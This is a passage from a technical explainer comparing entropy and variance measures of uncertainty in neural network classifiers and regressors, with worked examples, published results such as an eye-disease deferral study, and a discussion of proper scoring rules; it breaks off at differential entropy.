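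The difference matters most for the blocked view. Its between-pass variance is zero, the lowest possible value, while its total predictive variance is 0.5, the highest possible for two classes. Suppose a system sends every picture with a "predictive variance" above 0.3 to a person. If it uses the total variance, it sends both the blocked view and the sphynx. If it uses the summed between-pass variance, it sends only the sphynx and labels the blocked view itself, even though the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. A reported variance is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. The formula should also show whether the variance is averaged or summed over the classes, because the sphynx's between-pass variance is 0.2401 as a mean and 0.4802 as a sum.

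### Variance as expected squared error

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman et al., 2024) justifies both the variance and entropy measures in the same way, by treating uncertainty as the loss that even the best forecast cannot avoid.

Suppose a forecaster must state a probability that the sphynx is a cat, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a cat, 0 for a dog). The best forecast is the average over passes, 0.5, and its penalty is 0.25 for either label, which is the total variance for "cat". If the forecaster knew which pass was right, the forecast would be 0.99 or 0.01, and the average penalty would be 0.0099, the within-pass variance. The difference between the two penalties, 0.2401, is the between-pass variance. If the penalty is instead −ln of the probability stated for the correct label, the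 corresponding quantities are predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information.

Sale and colleagues then checked the summed variances against eight properties that a good set of measures should have. Six came from earlier work by Wimmer and colleagues. In terms of passes, the properties are as follows:

- No measure is ever negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero only when all passes agree.
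- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the passes spread evenly over all possible probability vectors.
- Moving the passes further apart without changing their average raises epistemic uncertainty and doesn't lower the total.
- Moving all passes towards equal class probabilities, with their spread unchanged, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty.
- Moving all passes by the same amount leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged.
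- Aleatoric uncertainty is zero if every pass is certain of some class.
- If the classes are divided into two groups, the uncertainty for all classes is at most the sum of the uncertainties for the groups.

They proved that the variance measures have all of these properties except half of the third. The total reaches its maximum when the passes spread evenly, but between-pass variance doesn't. For two classes, an even spread of probabilities between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12 (0.083) per class, far below the sphynx's 0.2401. It is debatable whether this is a fault. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) described the property as hard to satisfy and controversial in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, a preprint on the same measures.

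Variance has the sixth property, but mutual information does not. Suppose two passes give "cat" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for one input, and 0.02 and 0.22 for another. The gap is 0.2 and the between-pass variance is 0.01 per class for both inputs, but mutual information rises from 0.020 nats for the first to 0.054 for the second. Researchers disagree about whether a measure should behave this way, and the proofs cannot settle the question. Sale and colleagues found the increase counterintuitive because the passes are equally far apart, and if anything they would expect less uncertainty when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Toure and Stephens reject the sixth property because they consider a given gap more significant when the probabilities are small, and they want a measure that reflects this.

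### Experiments with variance and per-class values

Sale and colleagues mostly used ensembles of five networks in their experiments. In one test, they ranked images by total uncertainty, removed the most uncertain ones step by step, and measured the accuracy on the rest. The accuracy curves for predictive entropy and total predictive variance almost coincided on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Results were similar on medical scans and Fashion-MNIST.

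Another test used the epistemic measures to tell familiar images from out-of-distribution inputs. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five runs. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Between-pass variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.882 | 0.895 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.959 | 0.969 |
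| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The differences are small, and neither measure is consistently better. The near-perfect score in the last row is odd, because CIFAR-10.2 is a newer collection of the same ten kinds of object and should be much harder to tell from CIFAR-10 than house numbers are. The score suggests that the two sets differed in some other way, perhaps in how the images were prepared.

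Sale and colleagues argue for variance mainly because it gives a separate value for each class, which helps when some mistakes are worse than others. They did not aim to show that it beats entropy. Entropy can also give a value for each class by treating each one as a yes-or-no question, but the sum of those entropies is not the ordinary predictive entropy. In the preprint they also allowed a weight for each class, so that a dangerous disease could count for more in the sum of the variances.

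One illustration used whole-body scans from 1,014 patients, some with lung cancer, melanoma or lymphoma and others with no malignant tumours. For one patient, the between-pass variance was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A single overall score would only have shown that the ensemble lacked knowledge. With a separate value for each class, it was possible to see that doctors could be asked to label more examples of lung cancer and lymphoma. This was a single illustration, and a class can also have low variance because its probability is close to zero in every pass.

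A further experiment tested whether such advice works. The researchers trained an ensemble on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and found the class with the highest average between-pass variance. They then continued training while replacing that class's images with new ones, keeping the number per class constant. The class's variance fell by 58%, compared with an average of 37% for the other classes. On Fashion-MNIST, starting from 0.5% of the images, the declines were 79% and 39%. The other classes received no new images, so their decline presumably came from the additional training. The larger decline in the chosen class is consistent with between-pass variance reflecting missing data. A stronger test would also have given new images to a low-variance class to see whether its variance fell less.

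### Gaussian noise on the logits

All the measures so far start from the probabilities after softmax. Kendall and Gal model the noise in the logits, before softmax. They wanted classifiers to be able to give less weight to examples whose labels look unreliable, as regression networks do when they predict their own variance.

For each class, their network outputs two numbers, a mean logit f_k and a standard deviation σ_k. Together these describe a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, of possible logits. The class probabilities are then calculated as follows:

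1. Draw a random number ε_k for each class from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Compute the noisy logits f_k + σ_k ε_k and apply softmax to them.
3. Repeat with new random numbers and average the resulting probabilities.

The training loss is −ln of the average probability of the correct class. No exact formula for that average is known, so the method needs random draws. These add little computation because the network runs only once and only the softmax step repeats. The network learns σ_k from the ordinary labels, as in regression.

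A simplified example shows why the network would learn to use the noise. Without noise, logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" give "cat" a probability of 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the label is "cat" and 2.13 if it is "dog". If noise adds 3 to the "cat" logit or subtracts 3 from it with equal probability, the probability of "cat" becomes 0.99 or 0.27. The average is 0.63, which gives a loss of 0.46 for "cat" and 1.00 for "dog". The noise lowers the loss for an unexpected label and raises it for an expected one, so it reduces the average loss only on inputs where the label often differs from the network's top prediction.

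The resulting σ_k² measures aleatoric uncertainty, but it is not the within-pass variance p_k(1 − p_k). It has no upper limit, and it can be near zero for an ambiguous picture, because two equal logits give probabilities of 0.5 even without noise. The random draws are not stochastic passes, since the weights stay the same throughout. To capture epistemic uncertainty as well, Kendall and Gal combine the method with Monte Carlo dropout, which produces new values of f_k and σ_k in every pass.

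Luo and colleagues use a variant with a single logit for their two-class problem. One part of the network predicts the logit with dropout switched on, and a second part, without dropout, predicts the aleatoric uncertainty. A third part computes the variance of the Gaussian from this aleatoric uncertainty and the variance between passes, so disagreement between the dropout passes can also increase it. They object that earlier designs ignored epistemic uncertainty when setting this variance.

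## How entropy and variance differ in scale and ranking

For the ordinary cat, the blocked view and the sphynx, the entropy and variance measures lead to the same conclusions. But their values are on different scales, so a threshold chosen for one does not apply to the other. They can also rank the uncertainty of two inputs differently, mainly when a class has a small average probability.

### Ranges and thresholds

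The table gives the highest possible total uncertainty for three numbers of classes. The variance is the sum over all classes.

| Classes | Maximum predictive entropy, nats | Maximum predictive entropy, bits | Maximum total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 3.322 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 9.966 | 0.999 |

The maximum entropy grows with every added class, while the maximum variance stays below 1. Mutual information has the same maximum as predictive entropy, and summed between-pass variance has the same maximum as total variance. Mutual information and between-pass variance reach these maxima when every pass assigns probability 1 to a single class and the passes divide evenly among the classes.

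Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier refers a photograph to a person whenever the total uncertainty exceeds 0.6. If uncertainty is measured as entropy in nats, the classifier refers photographs whose top probability is below about 0.71. With entropy in bits, the cutoff is about 0.85. With total variance, it never refers a photograph, because the maximum is 0.5.

Entropy also depends more on the number of classes than variance does. Suppose a classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining classes. The entropy is 0.325 nats with two classes and 1.016 nats with a thousand, so a threshold of 0.6 nats would accept the first prediction and refer the second. The total variance only rises from 0.180 to 0.190, because it equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and the remaining classes contribute at most 0.01 to that sum.

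Entropy is usually normalised by dividing it by ln K, where K is the number of classes, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) does in tests on pulse signals from optical sensors. The result does not depend on the unit of entropy and has the range from 0 to 1 that *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) requires of any normalised measure.

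Between its end points, normalised entropy still depends on the number of classes. If a network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two classes and 0 to all the others, the normalised entropy is 1 with two classes, 0.301 with ten and 0.100 with a thousand. In the example with a top probability of 0.9, going from two classes to a thousand triples the entropy but lowers the normalised entropy from 0.469 to 0.147.

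Entropy and variance still differ after each is divided by its maximum. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, normalised entropy is 47% and normalised total variance is 36%. If those probabilities are right, the error rate is 10%, so neither measure matches it. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* includes a score, the uncertainty calibration error, that compares normalised entropy directly with the share of wrong predictions. This score can therefore be far from zero for a network whose probabilities are exactly right.

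A threshold may not carry over from one network to another, even with the same measure and classes. Toure and Stephens trained two Bayesian classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed in how freely their random weights could vary. The average mutual information was 0.039 nats for the classifier with more freely varying weights and 0.0045 nats for the other. They warn against reading such a low value as a sign that the network has learned more.

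### Ranking by total uncertainty

With two classes, predictive entropy and total variance always rank inputs in the same order, because both depend only on the top averaged probability and fall as it rises. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) points out that their curves also have nearly the same shape when scaled to the same maximum. If that maximum is 1, the two measures differ by at most about 0.11.

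With three classes, entropy and variance can rank predictions differently. Average class probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) have an entropy of 0.693 nats and a total variance of 0.5. Average class probabilities of (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) have a higher entropy, 0.819 nats, but a lower variance, 0.465. The second prediction has higher entropy because entropy gives more weight to the third class still being possible, while the first has higher variance because variance gives more weight to its lower top probability.

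### The expansion that links variance to mutual information

A short calculation connects mutual information with between-pass variance. It starts from the entropy term for one class, f(p) = −p ln p. Write m for the average probability of a class over the passes. Near m, a curve with slope f′(m) and second derivative −1/m is approximately

f(p) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)(p − m) − (p − m)² / (2m)

Now average both sides over the passes. The middle term vanishes, because the differences p − m average to zero. The average of (p − m)² is the variance, so the average of f(p) is about f(m) − Var(p)/(2m). Summing over the classes gives the expected entropy on the left and, on the right, the predictive entropy minus a correction. That correction is therefore approximately the mutual information:

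I ≈ ½ [Var(p₁)/m₁ + … + Var(p_K)/m_K]

Toure and Stephens derived this formula and use each class's term, Var(p_k)/(2m_k), as that class's share of the epistemic uncertainty. This term is the between-pass variance multiplied by a weight that grows as the class becomes less probable, so it can be called the weighted variance.

Smith and Gal had earlier found a simpler link by approximating the logarithm instead of the whole entropy term. They replaced ln p with p − 1, which turns p ln p into p² − p. Mutual information then becomes approximately the sum of the variances, with no division by the mean. They offered this to explain why variance, which they considered ad hoc, seemed to work about as well as mutual information. But p − 1 is close to ln p only when p is near 1. At p = 0.9, p − 1 is −0.100 and ln p is −0.105, whereas at p = 0.01 they are −0.99 and −4.61.

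The table compares the two approximations with the exact value for a two-class network. In each row, half the passes give "cat" the first probability and half give it the second.

| Probability of "cat" | Mutual information | Summed weighted variance | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.0201 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 (sphynx) | 0.637 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 0.001 or 0.099 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.0048 |

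When the passes lie close together around 0.5, the plain and weighted variances both approximate the mutual information almost exactly. For the sphynx, both are about 25% too low because the passes are too far from their average for the approximation to follow the curve closely. The two variances agree in these rows because both classes average 0.5, so the divisor 2m equals 1. In the last row, where "cat" averages 0.05, the plain variance is about a seventh of the mutual information, while the weighted variance is about three quarters of it.

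Toure and Stephens suggest checking the approximation by calculating the next term of the expansion, which depends on how lopsided the passes are around their average. They distrust a class's weighted variance if this term is more than 0.3 times its size. The check can miss errors when the passes split symmetrically. For the sphynx, the next term is zero, so the check doesn't flag a value that is 25% too low.

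### Why rankings reverse

Summed variance and mutual information can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. If a binary classifier's two forward passes give one input probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and another input 0.001 and 0.099, the first input has about four times the summed variance (0.020 against 0.0048), but the second has the higher mutual information (0.033 nats against 0.020).

The reversal happens because variance has little room when the average probability is small. A probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never more than p, and the average of p² is never more than m. The variance is the average of p² minus m², which gives

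Var(p) ≤ m(1 − m)

The variance across passes for a class with average probability m can be at most m(1 − m), which is 0.25 when m is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when m is 0.01. Toure and Stephens see this as a serious fault when the rare class is a dangerous disease. Dividing the variance by 2m changes the limit to (1 − m)/2, which approaches 0.5 as the class becomes rarer.

However, the weighted variance can overestimate mutual information. Suppose one pass in a hundred gives a class a probability of one and the other 99 give it zero. The class's exact share of the mutual information is 0.046 nats, but its weighted variance is 0.495, more than ten times as much. Toure and Stephens accept this because the exact share also shrinks towards zero for rare classes, and they want a measure that doesn't. For such classes, the weighted variance is better understood as a separate measure than as an approximation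 to mutual information.

Summing the weighted variance over many classes increases its excess over mutual information. For K classes, the sum can reach (K − 1)/2, which is 4.5 for ten classes and 499.5 for a thousand, while mutual information cannot exceed ln K. In one experiment with dropout on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the sum averaged 1.89 times the mutual information. Toure and Stephens propose either summing over only the most probable classes or multiplying each class's weighted variance by its average probability. The second remedy, however, cancels the division by the mean and leaves half the ordinary summed variance.

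Toure and Stephens also claim an advantage over mutual information that probably doesn't exist. Moving the passes further apart without changing their average should raise epistemic uncertainty, and they cite a proof by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information can violate this rule. But Sale and colleagues had already disputed that claim in their 2023 preprint, where they applied Jensen's inequality to each pass to prove that such a move never lowers mutual information. Because entropy is strictly concave, the same argument shows that mutual information rises.

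Large reversals in ranking occur only between inputs with very different average probabilities, and on real datasets the rankings usually agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the predicted probability, which ranks inputs in the same order as the variance. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was between 0.85 and 0.98 for dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks. At 0.85, about 92% of pairs were in the same order. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) tested how well several methods detected errors and unfamiliar inputs, and got similar results with the variance of the top class's probability and with mutual information.

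### Deferring photographs of the eye

The choice of measure is most likely to matter when the important classes are rare, as in Toure and Stephens' work on diabetic eye disease. Only 5.7% of their 7,948 test photographs showed the most serious grade, and the network gave that grade an average probability of about 0.06, which limits its variance to 0.056.

The comparison again uses the miss rate, which is the share of treatment cases that the network puts into a grade requiring no treatment, counting only photographs it doesn't defer to a person. The table gives the miss rate for three ways of producing the passes, averaged over every share of photographs the network might grade, from none to all, and lower values are better.

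| Uncertainty score | Bayesian network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.604 | 0.249 | – |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Variance, sum over all grades | 0.457 | 0.364 | – |
| Variance, sum over the two serious grades | 0.650 | 0.463 | 0.447 |
| Weighted variance, larger of the two serious grades | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Cross-boundary score | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

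With the Bayesian network, weighted variance had the lowest average miss rate, about a third lower than that of mutual information and less than half that of the unweighted variance of the serious grades. The comparison with unweighted variance is the fairest test of dividing by the mean, since both scores use only the serious grades.

The comparison with mutual information is less fair. Ordinary mutual information, predictive entropy and the variance of all grades don't account for which grades require treatment. Weighted variance summed over all grades ranked the photographs almost exactly as mutual information did (rank correlation 0.998), so the improvement must come from restricting the score to the serious grades. In a footnote, Toure and Stephens report a version of mutual information that first merges the four grades into two groups, "treatment" and "no treatment". It scored 0.284,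 tying their best result. They left it out of the main comparison because it isn't part of their framework and sometimes failed to produce a number when a group's probability was near 0 or 1. The usual convention of counting 0 ln 0 as zero might have prevented this failure.

Restricting mutual information to the serious grades did not always help. Toure and Stephens calculated it separately for each of the two serious grades against all other grades, then added the two values. The average miss rate was 0.452, slightly worse than for ordinary mutual information.

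The practical difference at a given workload can also be smaller than the averages suggest. When the network graded every photograph, it missed 655 of the 1,777 treatment cases, or 37%. When it graded only the 80% with the lowest uncertainty scores, it missed 30.2% of the treatment cases it graded with the best weighted variance, 33.9% with mutual information and 40.1% with entropy. Those rates correspond to about 390, 401 and 413 missed cases. Entropy had the highest rate partly because 42% of the treatment cases were sent to a person, compared with 27% for weighted variance and 33% for mutual information, so its rate was calculated over fewer cases. Weighted variance also had the lowest overall accuracy on the graded photographs of the ten scores tested, 82.7% against 84.2% for entropy.

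With Monte Carlo dropout, entropy rose from one of the worst scores to the second best, and weighted variance was about level with mutual information. Toure and Stephens think dropout makes the outputs across passes more skewed for rare grades, which makes the approximation less accurate. The weighted variance of the most serious grade passed their check for 63% of photographs with the Bayesian network, but for only 22% with dropout. They suggest that entropy did well because it includes aleatoric uncertainty, which is useful when the epistemic part is unreliable.

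This explanation does not cover the deep ensemble, where ordinary mutual information still did better than weighted variance even though the check accepted 85% of photographs for the same grade. The cross-boundary score did best for both dropout and the ensemble. It pairs each serious grade with each non-serious grade and is high when both have a high weighted variance and one probability tends to rise as the other falls. It therefore responds to the confusion that matters here, between treating and not treating a patient.

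Toure and Stephens also use the separate values to describe types of error. Photographs of the most serious grade that the network classified as healthy had almost the same average mutual information as those it classified one grade too low (0.024 and 0.027 nats). The weighted variance was highest for the moderate grade in the first group and for the healthy grade in the second, which they interpret as two different ways the network makes mistakes. However, moderate cases classified as healthy had nearly the same values as serious cases classified as healthy, so the pattern may depend more on the predicted grade than on the true one.

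### Unfamiliar inputs and noisy labels

To detect out-of-distribution inputs, Toure and Stephens summed the weighted variance over all classes. In one test, a network trained on pictures of clothing also received handwritten Japanese characters. In the other, a network trained to predict deaths among adult intensive-care patients from 44 measurements also received data on newborns. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five runs for the Bayesian networks.

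| Score | Clothing / characters, Bayesian | Adults / newborns, Bayesian | Adults / newborns, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 0.665 | 0.688 | 0.701 |
| Summed variance | 0.710 | 0.778 | 0.750 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 | 0.752 |
| Summed weighted variance | 0.735 | 0.815 | 0.753 |

The last three rows rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them are small and almost disappear with the ensemble. The type of network matters far more. Sale and colleagues scored above 0.95 with either measure on the same pair of clothing and character images, using ensembles of convolutional networks, which suit images better than the simple layers used here.

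The hospital data also show that a large rise in the average score need not mean good detection. With the Bayesian network, the average summed variance was 1.71 times as high for newborns as for adults, a larger ratio than for mutual information (1.61) or weighted variance (1.62). Yet summed variance had the lowest AUROC of the three. Most of its values were close to zero in both groups. A few high values raised the average but hardly affected AUROC, which depends on how often a newborn scores higher than an adult.

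Measuring the variance of a single class helped with eye disease but made it harder to detect unfamiliar inputs. The weighted variance of "dies" alone had an AUROC of 0.740, against 0.815 for both classes together, because most of the rise for newborns was in "survives". Someone looking for unfamiliar inputs doesn't know in advance which class's variance will rise.

In a third experiment, Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones and measured uncertainty on clean test images. Wrong labels add aleatoric uncertainty, so an ideal epistemic measure would not change. They divided the epistemic measure's percentage increase by the percentage increase in expected entropy, which gives 0 for an ideal measure and 1 if both rise by the same percentage. For Bayesian networks trained from scratch on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ratio stayed below 0.05 for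 both mutual information and weighted variance. Weighted variance had the lower ratio in nine of ten comparisons, but both ratios were so close to zero that the difference has little practical importance.

On CIFAR-10 they also tried a network with pretrained early layers that stayed fixed, so that only the last part had random weights. The ratios then ranged from 0.74 to 1.97, and mutual information was slightly better at every noise level. The training method therefore made a much greater difference than the choice between the two measures. They did not test plain variance in this experiment. A ratio of zero is also a debatable ideal, because a network learns less from each example when many labels are wrong, which could reasonably increase its epistemic uncertainty.

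### Log loss and squared loss

The measures disagree because they come from different penalties for a wrong forecast. The entropy measures come from log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the correct label, and the variance measures come from squared error. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* generalises this by defining the entropy associated with any loss as the lowest achievable average loss. For example, if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, this entropy is 1 minus the top probability.

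*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows that the loss determines the aleatoric and epistemic measures, provided it is proper, meaning that predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest average penalty. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) derives the same two families from log loss and squared loss, and *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses the connection to examine which measure suits which task.

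Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, conclude that uncertainty measures need no separate justification, because they are consequences of the chosen loss. Their starting point is a quantity they call subjective risk. It takes the outcomes from the model's own probabilities and applies the penalty to the true probabilities, so it is high when the model expects things that in reality are unlikely. Averaged over the passes, it has three parts:

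subjective risk = distance of the average prediction from the truth + disagreement between passes + average entropy of the passes

With log loss, the last two parts are mutual information and expected entropy. With squared loss, they are the between-pass and within-pass variance. For the sphynx, the true probability of "cat" is 1. A label drawn from the network's averaged probabilities is "cat" half the time, with a squared error of 0, and "dog" half the time, with a squared error of 1, so the risk is 0.5. This is the sum of 0.25 for the squared distance between the averaged and true probabilities of "cat", 0.2401 for between-pass variance and 0.0099 for within-pass variance.

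Calculating the first part, the distance from the truth, requires knowing the correct answer, so no uncertainty measure includes it. If all the passes were certain that the sphynx was a dog, this distance would be 1 and the other two parts would be zero.

The loss also explains the reversed rankings. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of 0.099, the penalty is 2.31 under log loss and 0.81 under squared loss. If the stated probability was 0.001, the penalties are 6.91 and 1.00. Passes that output 0.001 and 0.099 are therefore very different forecasts under log loss but nearly the same under squared loss. This sensitivity of log loss appears as the division by m in the expansion of mutual information. Alamri and colleagues describe the contrast between the losses as a difference in geometry. Squared loss measures distance in probability, but the more natural scale for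 log loss is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, 0.001 and 0.099 are 4.7 apart, while 0.4 and 0.6 are only 0.8 apart.

This changes the dispute over whether a measure of epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when all passes shift by the same amount. Variance does, but mutual information does not. Alamri and colleagues regard the requirement as a preference for the geometry of squared loss, so they don't consider failing it a defect in a measure based on log loss. Critics also object that mutual information is 0.193 nats when the passes spread evenly over all probabilities between 0 and 1, but 0.693 nats when half give 0 and half give 1. They wanted the even spread to count as the greatest ignorance. Alamri and colleagues reply in a similar way that epistemic uncertainty depends on how far the passes lie from their average, and passes split equally between 0 and 1 are as far from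 it as they can be.

This account explains why the measures disagree, but the user must still choose a loss. For a rare and dangerous disease, the difference between a 0.1% and a 10% risk may decide whether a patient gets a further test, which favours log loss. The same difference is irrelevant if a decision changes only when a probability crosses 0.5.

### One ensemble, two ways to use it

Alamri and colleagues argue that even the label "epistemic" depends on how the model is used. Suppose a hospital has trained four networks, and their outputs for some image match the four passes for the sphynx. If the hospital will eventually install only one of them, the disagreement of 0.637 nats is epistemic because it reflects uncertainty about which one that will be, and the expected entropy of 0.056 nats is aleatoric. If the hospital instead installs all four and uses their average, there is a single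 model and no uncertainty about which one will be used. The whole 0.693 nats is then the entropy of that model's prediction, which researchers would conventionally call aleatoric.

The two cases divide the same total differently. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data could remove, and that doesn't depend on what the hospital installs. Labelled pictures of hairless cats would bring the four networks' predictions closer together whether the hospital used one network or all four. The argument is more convincing as a warning that whether an uncertainty is reducible cannot be determined from a formula alone.

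Alamri and colleagues add a third interpretation, in which disagreement is useful diversity. They split the risk of a combined ensemble, averaged over possible training sets, into several terms, one of which is the disagreement between members, with a minus sign. They conclude that more disagreement is desirable, provided it is balanced against the other terms. But another term, the entropy of the combined prediction, contains the same disagreement with a plus sign, so the two cancel. This fits their observation that the subjective risk of an averaged ensemble equals the average subjective risk of its members. Averaging often improves accuracy, as it did for Lakshminarayanan and colleagues on ImageNet, but subjective risk does not reflect that improvement.

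## Variance and entropy for regression outputs

Regression outputs are already numbers, so their variance can be computed without one-hot encoding. Entropy must be redefined because there are no classes to sum over. The two measures also differ more in regression than in classification. As the predictions from different passes move further apart, variance grows without limit, but entropy soon stops rising.

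### One number per pass

Suppose the network that predicts the distance from a camera to the nearest object outputs only that distance. Four stochastic passes on one photograph give 10, 12, 11 and 13 metres. The average is 11.5 metres, the squared deviations are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, and their mean is 1.25 square metres. The square root, 1.12 metres, is easier to interpret because it has the same unit as the prediction.

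This between-pass variance measures only epistemic uncertainty. If all four passes gave 11.5 metres, the variance would be zero, even if the true distances in such photographs varied by several metres. Gal and Ghahramani therefore add a constant noise term. They calculate it from the dropout rate, the number of training examples, the strength of the training penalty on large weights, and a prior assumption about how quickly the function varies. If the constant is 4 square metres, the total variance for this photograph is 5.25 square metres. Because the term is the same for every photograph, it cannot change which ones rank as most uncertain.

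Noise is homoscedastic if its variance is the same for every input and heteroscedastic if its variance differs between inputs. A constant term suits only homoscedastic noise. Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* that data on materials often come from different laboratories, instruments and simulations, so the noise is rarely homoscedastic.

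The between-pass standard deviation also limits the expected error of the average prediction, under a strong assumption. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, assume that the true relationship is a random draw from the same distribution as the passes. The expected distance between the truth and the average prediction is then the same as for a random pass. For the four passes, this distance is 1 metre. It can never exceed the standard deviation, here 1.12 metres, because the mean of a set of distances is at most the square root of their mean square. Depeweg and colleagues used this limit to choose control policies whose real costs should stay close to the predicted ones. The limit fails if all the passes share the same error.

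### A second output for the noise

Kendall and Gal gave the network a second output, the noise variance σ², alongside the predicted mean μ. The training loss for an example with true value y is

loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

This loss is the negative natural log of the Gaussian density at y, with mean μ and variance σ², without the constant ½ ln 2π. The method is older than deep learning. Wager and colleagues trace it to Nix and Weigend in 1994 and credit its popularity to Kendall and Gal, and to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

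Suppose the prediction is wrong by 2 metres. The loss is 2.00 if the predicted variance is 1, 1.19 if it is 4, and 1.51 if it is 16. A variance of 1 makes the squared-error term large, and a variance of 16 makes the log-variance term large. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the minimum is at σ² = (y − μ)², which is 4 here. The error on a new photograph is unknown, so the network minimizes its expected loss by predicting the average squared error on similar photographs.

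A variance must be positive, but the last layer of a network can produce any number. Wager and colleagues therefore let the network output ln σ² and take the exponential to get the variance. Some programs also add a small constant, such as 10⁻⁶, to the variance to keep division by it stable.

### Adding the two variances

Each pass t now gives a mean μ_t and a variance σ_t². Within that pass, the average of the squared outcome is μ_t² + σ_t². Averaging over the passes and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ̄ gives the total predictive variance:

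total = (1/T) Σ_t (μ_t² + σ_t²) − μ̄²

= (1/T) Σ_t (μ_t − μ̄)² + (1/T) Σ_t σ_t²

The first term in the last line is the variance of the means, or between-pass variance. The second is the mean of the variances, or within-pass variance. For the photograph, suppose the passes predict these values:

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, metres | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | Variance of the means: 1.25 |
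| Variance, square metres | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Mean of the variances: 4 |

The total variance is 1.25 + 4 = 5.25 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of 2.29 metres. Disagreement between passes accounts for 24% of the total variance, so if the split is right, more training data could remove at most about a quarter of it. The standard deviations of the two parts, 1.12 and 2 metres, sum to 3.12 metres, which is more than the total standard deviation because only the variances add.

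This is the usual split for regression, according to *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty.

### How the noise output goes wrong

The Gaussian loss can prevent a network from learning the mean. The slope of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ², and training changes the weights in proportion to this slope. If two predictions are wrong by 1 metre, but one has a predicted variance of 1 and the other of 100, the first has a hundred times as much influence on the mean. Early in training, the network fits some inputs badly and raises the predicted variance there. Those inputs then have little influence, so the network may continue to fit them badly, and the predicted variance may include error from a pattern the network could have learned.

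*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends correcting this fault with a method that Seitzer and colleagues proposed in 2022. They multiply each example's loss by (σ²)^β and treat that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. With β = 0, the loss is unchanged. With β = 1, the variance cancels out of the gradient for the mean, so the network learns the mean as it would from squared error. In the example, β = 0.5 reduces the difference in influence from a hundredfold to tenfold.

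*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* describes a further problem with networks that have enough weights to fit almost anything. If each input has only one measured outcome, the data do not show how much of that outcome is signal and how much is noise. The network can pass exactly through every training point and predict no noise, or it can predict the same mean everywhere and treat all the variation as noise. The transition between these extremes is sharp. When the error is zero, the loss falls without limit as the variance shrinks, reaching −4.6 at a variance of 0.0001, so training favors the first extreme.

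Errors in the predicted mean also inflate the noise estimate. If the true noise variance is 4 m² and the predicted mean is consistently wrong by 3 m, the average squared error is 4 + 9 = 13 m². Predicting a variance of 13 m² then minimizes the loss, although more than two thirds of it comes from the model's error in the mean.

The same loss is often used to compare methods, where it has a related weakness. Kelen, Jung and Benczur, in *Quantification vs. Reduction*, found that errors in the mean strongly affect the score, while uncertainty about the variance hardly matters. A short calculation shows the same pattern. If the true variance is 4 and the mean is right, predicting a variance of 5 raises the average loss by only 0.012. If the variance is right, a mean that is wrong by 1 metre raises it by 0.125. A method can therefore score better just because it predicts the distance more accurately.

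Other proposals drop the Gaussian assumption. In quantile regression, the network predicts limits directly, such as the distance that 95% of outcomes fall below. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also mentions hybrid models, in which one component learns a flexible noise distribution and another estimates epistemic uncertainty.

### Differential entropy

A continuous outcome has a probability density p(y) instead of a list of probabilities. Differential entropy replaces the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral:

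h = −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy

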